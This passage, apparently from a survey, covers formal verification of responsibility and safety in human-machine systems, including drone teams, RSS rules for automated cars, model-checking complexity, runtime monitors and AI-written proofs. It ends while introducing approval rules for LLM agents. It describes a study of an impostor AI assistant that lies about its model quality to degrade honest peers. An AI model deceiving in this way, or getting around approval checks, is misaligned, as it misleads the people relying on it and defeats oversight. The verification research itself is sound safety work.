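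The crash site also raises a question about responsibility that the study doesn't check. Suppose the silver commander refuses to authorise a crash that would damage the team's equipment, and the drone wrecks a row of the public's cars instead. By the three-condition definition, the commander is responsible for the damage to the cars, because authorising the crash would have prevented it. Nobody is responsible at this point for the broader outcome "the drone damages something", since both answers lead to damage.

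Questions of this kind need formulas about strategies, such as ⟨⟨silver commander⟩⟩ G ¬hit hangar, which means "the silver commander can keep the drone away from the hangar". MCMAS can check such formulas, including when agents are limited to uniform strategies. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use only CTL and knowledge operators, although they describe their goal as meaningful control shared between people and machines. *Collective Responsibility in Multiagent Settings*, which cites the 2019 paper, calls it an open problem to determine who is responsible, blameworthy or accountable in such a team.

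### The results

The specification has 31 formulas, and the model has about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states. Eleven agents with about 3,400 local states each could produce this many. MCMAS took 9.521 seconds, which is possible only because it processes large sets of states at once instead of one by one.

MCMAS also returned a counterexample to a formula about the silver commander's authorisation, a run in which the commander refuses to let the drone hit the hangar. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use such runs as explanations, because an engineer can follow one step by step and see why an action was not permitted.

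Formula 14 allows the commander to refuse and formula 16 specifies what happens next, so the refusal is not a design fault. The failed formula must have required the commander to approve. Its failure is desirable because it shows that the modelled commander can refuse. If a checker found no such counterexample, the commander's approval would be a formality.

Two fairness conditions restrict the checker to runs in which drones 1 and 2 keep returning to the state of moving towards a task. They are meant to exclude unrealistic runs, such as one where a drone hovers forever. If a crashed drone 1 stayed on the ground for good, however, they would also exclude every run with such a crash, and formulas 15 and 16 would be true whatever the drone had hit. The model therefore has to put crashed drones back into service.

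### Where does the ranking come from?

The engineer chooses the utilities. If the engineer ranked cars above people, the drone would list hitting people as the permitted action, and formula 9 would still be true. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to human bias, but they argue that the engineer compares consequences only on the basis of the field's codes of conduct or safety regulations, such as the code for humanitarian drones.

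This helps with the clearest cases, but such codes are usually too general to rank everything a drone might hit. The first rule of the humanitarian code, in the text that ICTworks reproduces, is to put safety above all other concerns, and it adds that "humanitarian benefits should clearly outweigh risks to persons or properties". Under this rule, an engineer should take risks to both people and property seriously, but it doesn't help to choose between a hangar and a car park, or between a herd of cows and a power line. Codes also change, so an engineer would have to review the ranking after each revision. WeRobotics' *New! Fully Revised Code of Conduct on Using UAVs in Humanitarian Action* (2020), for example, announced a complete revision six years after the first version.

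Abeywickrama and Ramchurn list several other limitations. The engineer has to know all situations, actions and consequences in advance. The engineer also judges whether the model has resolved a dilemma correctly, by looking through the simulations and counterexamples, and the researchers would like a stronger measure. The explanations are simulation steps, which would help little if a commander wanted to know why the drone refused a request. The researchers have not yet run tests with real users.

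### Ethical choices in unmanned aircraft

Computer scientists at Liverpool had earlier verified a similar kind of ranking. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, studied an unmanned aircraft that normally follows the rules of the air. If none of its usual plans works, it asks a planner for new ones, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate, and picks the least bad. It looks first at the most serious concern that each plan violates. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it has three options:

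| Route | Concerns at risk, with their rank (4 is the most serious) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to itself (1), damage to the runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Go straight on | hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left, but the program printed in the paper has the ranks in reverse order, with 4 for damage to itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. By the paper's rule for comparing plans, an aircraft with this ranking would go straight on and hit the other aircraft. This is probably a slip in the printed listing, but it shows the weakness of such checks, because the statement "the aircraft never picks a plan that its ranking makes worse than another available plan" is true with either order.

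Dennis and colleagues verified essentially this statement for a second scenario, in which an intruder approaches head-on and doesn't give way. The check allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any moment and each plan to succeed or fail. It showed that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious.

Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds, although there were only 54 states. Each state required more work because the checker ran the aircraft's decision-making program, whereas Abeywickrama and Ramchurn checked a model of a design. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes this as verifying the actual implementation, so a programmer can't introduce new mistakes when turning a verified design into code.

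The result covers only the aircraft's reasoning. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) state in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the aircraft chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If its camera misses a group of people in a field, it may land on them and still satisfy the property.

A ranking can also look right and lead to a terrible decision. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that must respond to a fire at night. It can turn on the lights, tell everyone to leave, or do both. Safe residents have a utility of +10, and having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity. Doing both has a total utility of +9, so the utilitarian rule would permit it. But the designers had instead chosen the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence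 as a means to a good one. People need the lights to see their way out, so the lights are a means to safety, and the house does not evacuate them. Dennis and Fisher doubt that users asked to approve these values would have noticed the problem.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of property. One is that the system follows its ethical theory correctly, which is what the properties of the unmanned aircraft establish. The other is that it does the right thing in particular scenarios where people agree on the answer, for example that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. For the drones, such a property could be

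AG((lost contact ∧ empty field in reach) → AX ¬hit people).

This formula doesn't mention utilities, so it would be false if the engineer entered them in the wrong order and the drone acted on them. People who disagree about the football stadium can still agree on the formula.

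## How is blame for a road collision turned into a rule that can be proved?

When one car runs into the back of another, most people blame the driver behind for not keeping enough distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turn conventions like this into formulas that an automated car can follow among human drivers. They developed the model at the company Mobileye and call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

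The argument for a rule is that testing alone would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that an automated car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles and repeat the test after every change to its planning software.

No rule can keep a car out of every collision. On a busy motorway, a car with others on all sides can't escape if they steer into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims for a car that never causes a collision. It formalizes five common-sense rules: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

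### How far behind is far enough?

Suppose two cars drive in the same lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at speed v_f. The safe distance depends on four parameters:

- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time
- b_min, the weakest braking that the rear car applies afterwards
- b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car

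In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. Three distances then matter:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v_r + aρ.
2. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rear car therefore travels another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min).
3. The front car travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops.

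The rear car must not use up the gap plus the front car's stopping distance, so the safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative.

The formula compares only where the cars stop. This is enough if b_min is smaller than b_max, because once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

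For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the formula gives:

| | ρ = 1 s | ρ = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, during the response time | 21.5 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 66.1 m | 57.8 m |
| Front car, while braking (subtracted) | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe distance | 62.6 m | 43.2 m |

A quicker response shortens the rear car's stopping distance because the car travels less far before it brakes and is also going more slowly when it starts to brake. Delays lengthen that distance, which matters for cars that leave some of their computing to remote machines, the subject of *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

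### Who is to blame?

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, which is large enough to leave a small margin between two cars if both swerve towards each other during the response time and then correct. A situation is dangerous if both the distance along the road and the sideways distance are unsafe. Cars driving side by side in their own lanes are therefore not in danger, although the distance between them along the road is zero.

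Once a situation is dangerous, each car must make a proper response, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the distance along the road became unsafe last, the rear car must not accelerate by more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If the sideways distance became unsafe last, both cars must stop moving towards each other.

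A road user is responsible for a collision if it did not give its proper response. Suppose one car cuts in 10 m ahead of another and brakes, and the second car hits it from behind. The sideways distance between them became unsafe last, so the proper response was to stop moving sideways. The first car kept moving sideways, so it is responsible.

Blame in RSS depends on breaking a rule, whereas passive responsibility depends on having had the power to prevent the harm, so the two can lead to opposite verdicts. Under the three-condition definition, the man who braked for a yellow light was the only person responsible when the lorry hit him. Under RSS, the lorry driver is responsible, because the lorry's weak brakes required a longer following distance (unless the man braked harder than b_max). RSS also treats blame as all or nothing, while other methods divide it by degree. *Learning Probabilistic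 Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026), for example, learns the shares from records of how people behave.

### What exactly is proved?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that always gives its proper response never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. A collision can happen only in a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins when the gap shrinks to the safe distance. From then on, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If the gap becomes safe again, the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

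The argument also extends to roads with several lanes, junctions and places with limited visibility. If all road users follow the rules, there are no collisions, so if two cars in full view of each other collide, at least one of them broke the rules.

The other result, that a compliant car is never to blame, is true by definition, because blame means failing to comply. It would be worthless if the rules sometimes conflicted, so that no car could obey them all. The designers avoided this by having each nearby car impose only an upper limit on acceleration, so a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. A rule that cars must speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind would have allowed such conflicts, because the car ahead might be braking at the same time.

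A court could still disagree with the definition. Hasuo (2022) notes in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the five common-sense rules are informal, so nobody can strictly prove that the formulas respect them. Hasuo argues informally that they do, and expects manufacturers to value clear limits on liability.

The definition also leaves a responsibility gap. Suppose a yellow car follows a red one at a safe distance. The red car swerves at the last moment around a stationary blue car, which the yellow car then hits. The yellow car could not see the blue one and was entitled to assume that the red car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The red car broke the rules but did not collide with anything. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no car is clearly responsible. Under the conditions that Künnemann and colleagues use for security protocols, the red car would be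 the one responsible, because its rule-breaking was enough to cause the crash.

### Where do human drivers come in?

RSS sets bounds on what a reasonable road user might do, but it does not model how people drive through procedures, slips or probabilities. Under these bounds, a driver ahead may brake at any rate up to b_max, a hidden car may approach a junction at any speed up to some limit, and a pedestrian who faces a red light will stay on the pavement. The proof covers all behaviour within these bounds but does not apply outside them.

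Wider bounds cover more drivers but make the car drive more cautiously. In the example with a response time of 1 s, raising b_max from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the safe distance from 62.6 to 67.6 m. With no limit on b_max, the car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the safe distance would be 87.6 m.

Drivers can exceed a braking limit of 8 m/s². According to Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but some on public roads probably can. Suppose a driver brakes at 9 m/s² because a child has run into the road. The car stops after 22.2 m instead of the 25 m it would need at 8 m/s², and in the worst case an automated car 62.6 m behind hits it at about 4.7 m/s. Under RSS, the human driver is responsible for the collision because they braked harder than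 the limit.

The parameters can differ for people and machines, since people usually respond more slowly. If we assume a human driver responds in 1 s, someone who keeps the familiar two-second gap at 20 m/s is only 40 m behind and should be braking under the rule. Many careful drivers would break this rule every day. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a system that helps them by braking preventively according to a version of RSS.

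Mistakes in the numbers can shift the blame as well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian who runs along a residential street at 10 km/h. They say a car may enter the pedestrian's path only if it is more than about 15 m away, and otherwise the pedestrian may blame the car. But with their parameters (a response time of 0.5 s, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s²), the formula gives only about 5 m. If a car pulls out 10 m ahead and the pedestrian runs into it, the car is responsible under the printed figure but not under the formula.

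Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. The engineering association IEEE (2022) has published a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions that safety models for automated cars must consider, and lists an amendment from 2025. One question in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) is whether a car should allow for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The standard does not require a particular technology, so a manufacturer can use it without adopting RSS. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) also presents RSS thresholds as one option for measuring whether a car keeps a safe margin. An agreed list of assumptions makes safety claims easier to compare, but it does not show how people actually drive.

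### Proofs for longer manoeuvres

A car that keeps a safe distance may still fail to get where it needs to go. For example, a car that has to make an emergency stop at a certain point on the hard shoulder may have other traffic in its way. If it follows only the original rules, it may keep braking behind the other vehicles and never get across.

Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, extend RSS so that it can also guarantee that the car reaches its goal. They use a program logic, which is a set of rules for proving what a program does. Its statements have the form

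{P} α {Q} : S.

This means that if condition P is true when the control program α starts, then the program finishes, Q is true at the end, and S is true throughout. For the car on the hard shoulder, P means that the car starts in a suitable position, Q means that it has stopped at the right point, and S means that it is keeping a safe distance.

The logic lets engineers prove a long manoeuvre safe one part at a time. If a lane change ends with condition B true, and the final stop is safe whenever it starts with B true, the two together are safe. A team can derive the rules for a complex scenario this way in a few weeks, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*. However, each of the many kinds of scenario needs its own rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023)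 addresses intersections.

The proof for the hard shoulder assumes that all other cars keep a constant speed, which human drivers rarely do. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, therefore add a fallback. If another car changes speed, the automated car returns to the original rules and tries again later. They prove two guarantees:

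- If the others keep their speed, the car stops at the right point and keeps a safe distance on the way.
- If the others change speed, the car still avoids hitting anyone ahead, but it may not reach its goal.

A car's usual planning software is too complex for such a proof, so the design adds a simple monitor that checks the safety conditions and hands control to a verified program when they are about to fail. Eberhart and colleagues tested this in simulation with a research prototype of a planner from Mazda. There were no collisions, and the car reached its stopping point whenever the other cars did not brake. In one run, when a car braked briefly, the automated car delayed its lane change and then merged in front of another car as planned. When the braking lasted longer, it merged behind that car instead.

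### Slopes, ice and measurement errors

All these proofs take the braking limits as given. Koopman and colleagues studied how real roads affect those limits. Intel, which was using RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye, funded the study.

On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking deceleration of both cars by about 1 m/s². In the example with a response time of 1 s, this alone increases the safe distance from 62.6 to about 81 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for steering and have less left for braking. Friction can also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road, for example if the car ahead brakes on a cleared track and the one behind is on ice just beside it.

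Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and a front car that can brake at up to 1 g:

| Weakest braking of the rear car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g (ice) | 695.3 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would be safe, but nobody would want to use it on a dry road.

The car also has to measure speeds and distances, and its sensors make errors. If they report 20 m/s for a car ahead that is actually travelling at 18 m/s, the calculated safe following distance is almost 5 m too short. Larger errors can make the proof irrelevant. The Uber car in the 2018 crash repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian, and a distance rule doesn't help if the car is wrong about what is in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem and propose solving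 it with independent sensing systems that check each other.

Koopman and colleagues also found a type of collision that the formula misses. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, but the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car is briefly faster than the front car and would hit it before either stops, unless the gap is at least about 2.4 m. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but software that applies the formula to every pair of cars could allow too small a gap. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula.

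One proposal for handling changing road conditions is to divide driving into many small domains, such as "flat, dry road" and "steep road with possible ice", each with its own limits and its own proof. The car then has to recognize which domain it is in. This confines the uncertainty to a single judgment, and the car can act cautiously when it isn't sure.

### Can a car avoid blame without avoiding harm?

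Under RSS, a car that approaches a crossing at a green light may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there. If the pedestrian steps out when it is too late to stop, the car is not responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that it can therefore drive at normal speed. A critic could object that a manufacturer might build a car that is never to blame but hits people a considerate driver would have avoided.

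Their answer is the fifth rule. If another road user fails to respond properly, the car must take evasive action, provided that it has a manoeuvre that would

- prevent the collision if the other road user carries on as before, and
- respect the car's duties to everyone else.

A car that could have swerved safely and did not is therefore to blame, even if the other driver made the first mistake.

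This answers much of the objection, but the duty begins only when the situation is already dangerous. It doesn't require the car to slow down when a ball rolls into the street. Koopman and colleagues would handle this case by switching to a domain with a very low speed, since a child may follow the ball. The fifth rule also ignores how bad a collision would be. It forbids a car from moving dangerously close to a neighbouring car, even if the car would otherwise kill a pedestrian and the move could at worst scrape the neighbour's door.

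The proofs also contain an assumption based on blame. When other cars change speed, the guarantee for the hard shoulder holds only if none of them hits the automated car from behind. Eberhart and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the automated car would not be responsible for such a collision. But if the automated car brakes more often or more suddenly than people expect, it could cause more of these collisions without violating anything in the proof.

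A different test is to ask what a good driver would have done. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays simulated conflicts with the other car's path unchanged, but replaces the tested car's reaction with that of a reference driver. The main reference driver is a model that brakes gradually as the risk rises, based on the United Nations' standard of a competent and careful driver. RSS is an additional check. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the tested car could have avoided it too, regardless of who broke the rules first.

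## How large a system can be checked?

The proofs for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treat cars in pairs, so they don't get longer when traffic gets heavier. A model checker usually has to consider all agents together, and the number of combinations of their states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of 11 agents can be in 20 local states, there are 20¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, combinations. A computer that examined a million of them per second would need six and a half years, and with a twelfth agent it would need 130 years. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem.

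MCMAS could still check the drone team's 7 × 10³⁸ states in seconds, because it never lists them.

### Storing sets of states as formulas

A symbolic model checker describes a set of states with one formula. For example, "drone 1 is on the ground" covers about ten trillion of the combinations above but mentions only one agent.

The usual way to store such formulas is a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions asked in a fixed order. Suppose 11 machines each have an alarm, and we want to represent the 1,024 situations in which an odd number of alarms are on. We can recognize these situations by going through the alarms in order and tracking only whether the count so far is odd or even. The diagram merges all paths that no longer need to be told apart, so it contains only 21 questions, one for the first alarm and two for each of the others. Each extra alarm doubles the number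 of situations but adds only two questions.

The ATL algorithm can work directly on these diagrams. In ATL\*AS, the tool built by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, one round for "the group can always avoid harm" goes roughly like this:

1. Find all transitions that leave the current set of harmless states.
2. Collect every pair of a state and a choice by the group that the other agents could turn into such a transition.
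3. Discard these pairs, and keep only the states in which the group has a choice left.

In the three-state example, step 1 finds the transition to harm, step 2 collects "start, allow", and step 3 keeps the start state because "stop" remains. Each step processes the whole set at once, so the computation it needs depends on the size of the diagrams and not directly on the number of states.

The diagrams can be large, depending on the order of their questions. Suppose each of the 11 machines has a display, and we want the situations in which every display shows correctly whether its machine is acting. If the question about each machine is followed immediately by the one about its display, the diagram needs 33 questions. If all the questions about machines come first, the diagram has to store 11 answers at once and needs 6,141 questions. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone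 Teams*, likewise warns that how a modeller encodes the states strongly affects how fast MCMAS runs.

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared two versions of their checker on a simple system with a counter, testing whether a group of agents can drive the counter to its maximum. The version that lists the states took over 27 hours for almost 500,000 states, while the symbolic version took under an hour and a half for more than 3 million.

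A small model can still take a long time to check if the property is complicated. The same researchers also tested a system in which several processes compete for a shared resource, checking whether each process can ensure that it never waits forever. With six processes, the model has only 257 states, but an older tool, MCMAS-SL[1G], took almost 17 hours. ATL\*AS took 21 seconds, mainly because it uses newer algorithms. In another test, they kept the model at about 1,000 states and lengthened the formula, which described a chain of events that must happen in order. ATL\*AS could handle 18 events, but with 19, the programs that translate the formula ran out of resources.

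### How hard are the problems in theory?

Complexity theory describes how the work grows in the worst case. The results below come from Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, Kurpiewski, Mu and Najib, and Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems*. ATL\* extends ATL by allowing several temporal operators after one strategy prefix, as in the property about waiting processes.

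| Problem | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, agents see everything | P-complete | The time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and the formula. |
| ATL\*, agents see everything | 2EXPTIME-complete | The time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. |
| ATL, agents see part of the state and have no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | A proposed strategy is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. |
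| ATL, agents see part of the state and remember everything | undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer for every model. |
| Mu and Najib's logic with responsibility shares | in PSPACE | The memory needed grows at most polynomially, but the time may grow exponentially. |

The first row is less encouraging than it sounds, because "the size of the model" means the total number of states and transitions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

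### Why is hidden information so costly?

If the supervisor sees everything, the checker can look for a good action in each state separately. With 1,000 states and two buttons, it has only 2,000 state-button pairs to consider in each round.

Now suppose the supervisor sees only a screen with 20 possible displays. The number of strategies falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2²⁰ (about a million), but the problem is harder. A button that works in one state may fail in another with the same display, so the checker can no longer consider each state separately. In the worst case, it may have to try a large share of the million strategies, and each extra display doubles their number.

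Checking is harder when the supervisor has memory, because the supervisor can then respond to the whole sequence of displays. There are 400 sequences of two displays and 8,000 of three, and the sequences can be of any length. An algorithm still exists for a single agent working alone. The problem becomes undecidable when agents with different information have to work together, such as a person at a screen and a machine with its own sensors, because the right action for one can depend on what the others may have seen.

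People are hard to model in a way that can be checked, because they usually see only part of a situation and remember some of what they have seen. A supervisor modelled without memory can't follow the rule "stop the machine at the second alarm" unless the screen shows how many alarms there have been. One compromise is to give the modelled person a small, fixed memory, such as a counter with the values "none", "one" and "two or more". The problem then stays decidable, but the counter can triple the number of states.

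Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli use a different workaround in a model of a cyberattack. Two automated defenders protect five servers and see warning signs only on the servers they inspect. The warning signs set a level of suspicion, which determines what a defender may do to a server and prevents it from taking drastic action without evidence. The researchers then check the model as if the defenders saw everything. They find that the defenders need a shared budget of between 10 and 14 units, depending on how they turn warning signs into suspicion. Real defenders may need larger budgets, because the check lets a defender choose among the permitted actions using facts it could not have observed.

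### What does responsibility add?

An ordinary ATL formula names one group, but a checker may have to consider many to find every group responsible for a harm. Eleven agents can form 2,047 non-empty groups, and as many as 462 of these can be minimal, meaning that the group could have prevented the harm but no smaller group within it could have.

If everyone sees everything, adding a member to a group never takes away its power, so the checker can confirm that a group of five is minimal by removing each member in turn and checking the remaining four. That takes five checks instead of 30, one for each smaller group. This shortcut fails under Gladyshev and colleagues' definition, which requires every member to know that the plan works, so adding one uninformed member can take away the group's power.

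Kurpiewski did a small search of this kind for a factory in which robots carry parts between machines, to find how many robots an attacker must control to be able to disrupt production. With three robots, the attacker needed to control two. If the robots also had batteries to recharge, controlling one was enough.

Shapley shares need even more work, because they average over all coalitions. To compute one agent's share among 11, Mu and Najib's algorithm goes through all 1,024 subsets of the other ten and computes two probabilities for each, one with the agent and one without. Each calculation takes polynomial time, and the algorithm keeps only a running total, which is why the problem is in PSPACE. The running time still grows with the number of subsets. With 30 agents there would be about 537 million, which would take 17 years at one second each. An analyst could estimate the shares instead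 of computing them exactly, using a random sample of the orders in which agents return to their strategies.

### Abstraction and approximation

If a model is too large to check, an engineer can merge states that differ only in unimportant details, which is called abstraction. For example, three drones, each with 100 possible battery levels, have a million combinations. If it only matters whether each drone has enough charge to land, there are eight combinations.

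The merged model leaves some outcomes undetermined. For example, a drone with "enough" charge may or may not still have enough after its next flight, depending on the exact level. To prove that the supervisor can prevent harm, the engineer assumes that every such outcome goes against the supervisor. If the supervisor can still prevent harm, the result also holds in the full model. To prove that the supervisor can't prevent harm, the engineer assumes that every such outcome goes in the supervisor's favour. If the supervisor fails under the first assumption but succeeds under the second, the checks are inconclusive and the engineer needs a finer abstraction.

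Kurpiewski's tool STV applies the same idea to formulas. It replaces a hard-to-check formula about agents with incomplete information with two easier ones, one stronger and one weaker. The original is true if the stronger formula is true, and false if the weaker one is false. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. A simple way to weaken a formula is to assume that the agents see everything, since agents who fail even then would also fail with less information.

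The dissertation compares this approximation with exact checks by MCMAS on Selene, an electronic voting protocol. The four formulas concern a coercer who orders people to vote for a certain candidate and wants to find out whether they obeyed. In a model with 22,365 states, the exact check had not finished after two hours, while the approximation took seconds. However, the approximation was often inconclusive, settling only 10 of 28 cases for the seven models that fitted in memory. The exact check settled eight others, so it makes sense to run both.

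Another method models only what one agent can experience. Kurpiewski tested it on a simple election, checking whether a voter can vote for a chosen candidate without giving a coercer proof. With five voters, checking the full model took 2,659 seconds. The smaller model took about 9 seconds to build and less than a hundredth of a second to check. But when voters could not vote again, the building time grew quickly, to more than an hour for eight voters. The method works well here because the voters affect each other only through the coercer. A supervisor who has to coordinate with several machines would probably benefit less.

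Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023), in *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, show how far approximation can go. In their system, each person has an AI assistant that learns from local data and then exchanges what it has learned with its neighbours in a ring. One assistant is an impostor that lies about the quality of its model. They asked whether the impostor can keep the quality of every honest assistant below a limit:

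| Agents | States | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 886 | less than 0.1 s |
| 3 | 79,806 | 151 s |
| 4 | 6,538,103 | 1.4 hours |
| 5 | 93,581,930 | 7.2 hours |
| 6 | unknown | stopped after 8 hours |

Kurpiewski and colleagues used a server with 991 GB of memory, so a larger computer would not help much. The results were conclusive in every case that finished. The impostor can hold back at least one honest assistant but has no strategy that is sure to hold back all of them. The researchers conclude that the design guarantees at least one good assistant, but this doesn't follow, because the honest assistants may be unable to guarantee a good result even if the impostor can't guarantee a bad one.

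Choosing among these methods takes expertise. VITAMIN, the modular checker that also handles natural strategies, is meant to choose automatically. As an illustration, Ferrando and Malvone suggest listing the states when a model has fewer than 50, using symbolic methods for up to 100, and using abstraction for larger models. These thresholds seem very low given what ATL\*AS and STV can handle, and the paper reports no measurements to support them. VITAMIN can also help beginners build a model by asking for the agents, states, actions and transitions one at a time, then drawing the result. This is useful for a system like the three-state example, but a model of a drone team would be too large to enter this way.

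### Checking the rest while the system runs

An engineer who can't check the whole model in advance can check part of it and watch the rest in operation. The program that watches is called a runtime monitor. Ferrando and Malvone combine the two for agents with hidden information and memory, the undecidable case. Take the formula

⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩ G ¬harm,

which means that the supervisor can reach a state from which they can keep harm away for good. The procedure has three steps:

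1. Find parts of the model in which the supervisor sees everything.
2. Use an ordinary model checker to find the states there in which the inner formula, ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩ G ¬harm, is true, and label them "in control".
3. While the system runs, let a monitor report when it reaches a state with this label.

The monitor's result applies only to the current run, so a system that reaches "in control" today may not do so tomorrow. Ferrando and Malvone point out that a run still supports some conclusions about the model. If the agents reach a goal once, they can reach it when they all cooperate, and if they miss it, the goal is not inevitable. Neither result shows whether the supervisor could have reached the goal alone, which is what matters for responsibility.

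Monitors also suit some properties better than others. A monitor can detect harm that has already happened, but it cannot rule out later harm while the run continues.

### Proofs written by AI

A proof can cover any number of states without listing them, but proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company, working with Theorem, used its language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines.

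Nobody has to read all those lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof. If a language model's proof is rejected, the model tries again.

The same approach could help verify systems of people and machines. Aruta and colleagues already have a language model propose strategies for VITAMIN to check. If the language model also wrote a proof that its strategy works, the method could extend to systems too large for an exhaustive search. Undecidability means only that no single algorithm can settle every case, so it doesn't rule this out. If these proofs took little work to produce, engineers could also repeat the verification after every change to the design.

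However, a proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees for the libraries cover those entry points for inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor with Linux. The definitions and assumptions are comparatively easy to write down here, because the code is an exact text and a published standard defines what a RISC-V processor does with each instruction. No such standard defines what a supervisor does when an alarm sounds. If the model assumes that supervisors answer within two seconds, the proof checker accepts this even if real ones take ten. It would also accept a proof of the drone team's formula about manual control, which leaves out the emergencies it was meant to cover.

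When a proof takes little compute, it is practical to verify the same design with many models of the supervisor, for example with response times of two, five and ten seconds, or with one step of the procedure skipped. Engineers then know how slow or forgetful a supervisor can be before the guarantee fails, and can test whether real supervisors stay within that limit.

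## Can agents built on language models be checked in the same way?

An agent built on a language model receives a task in ordinary language, and the model decides step by step what to do. The agent acts by calling tools, which are functions the surrounding program provides, such as "look up an order" or "pay an invoice".

The drones in the rescue study had a list of local states and a protocol with the actions available in each. A language model has no such short list. Its next step depends on all the text it has received, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Abstraction doesn't solve the problem. A small change in wording can change what the model does, so it is hard to know which texts an engineer can safely merge.

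A checker therefore has to treat the language model as a black box and analyze something more exact: the program around it, its tool calls, or the messages it exchanges with other agents. For example, an agent might handle a company's invoices and be required never to pay one without a person's approval.

### The payment rule as a formula

A simple version of the rule in LTL is

G ¬pay ∨ (¬pay U approve),

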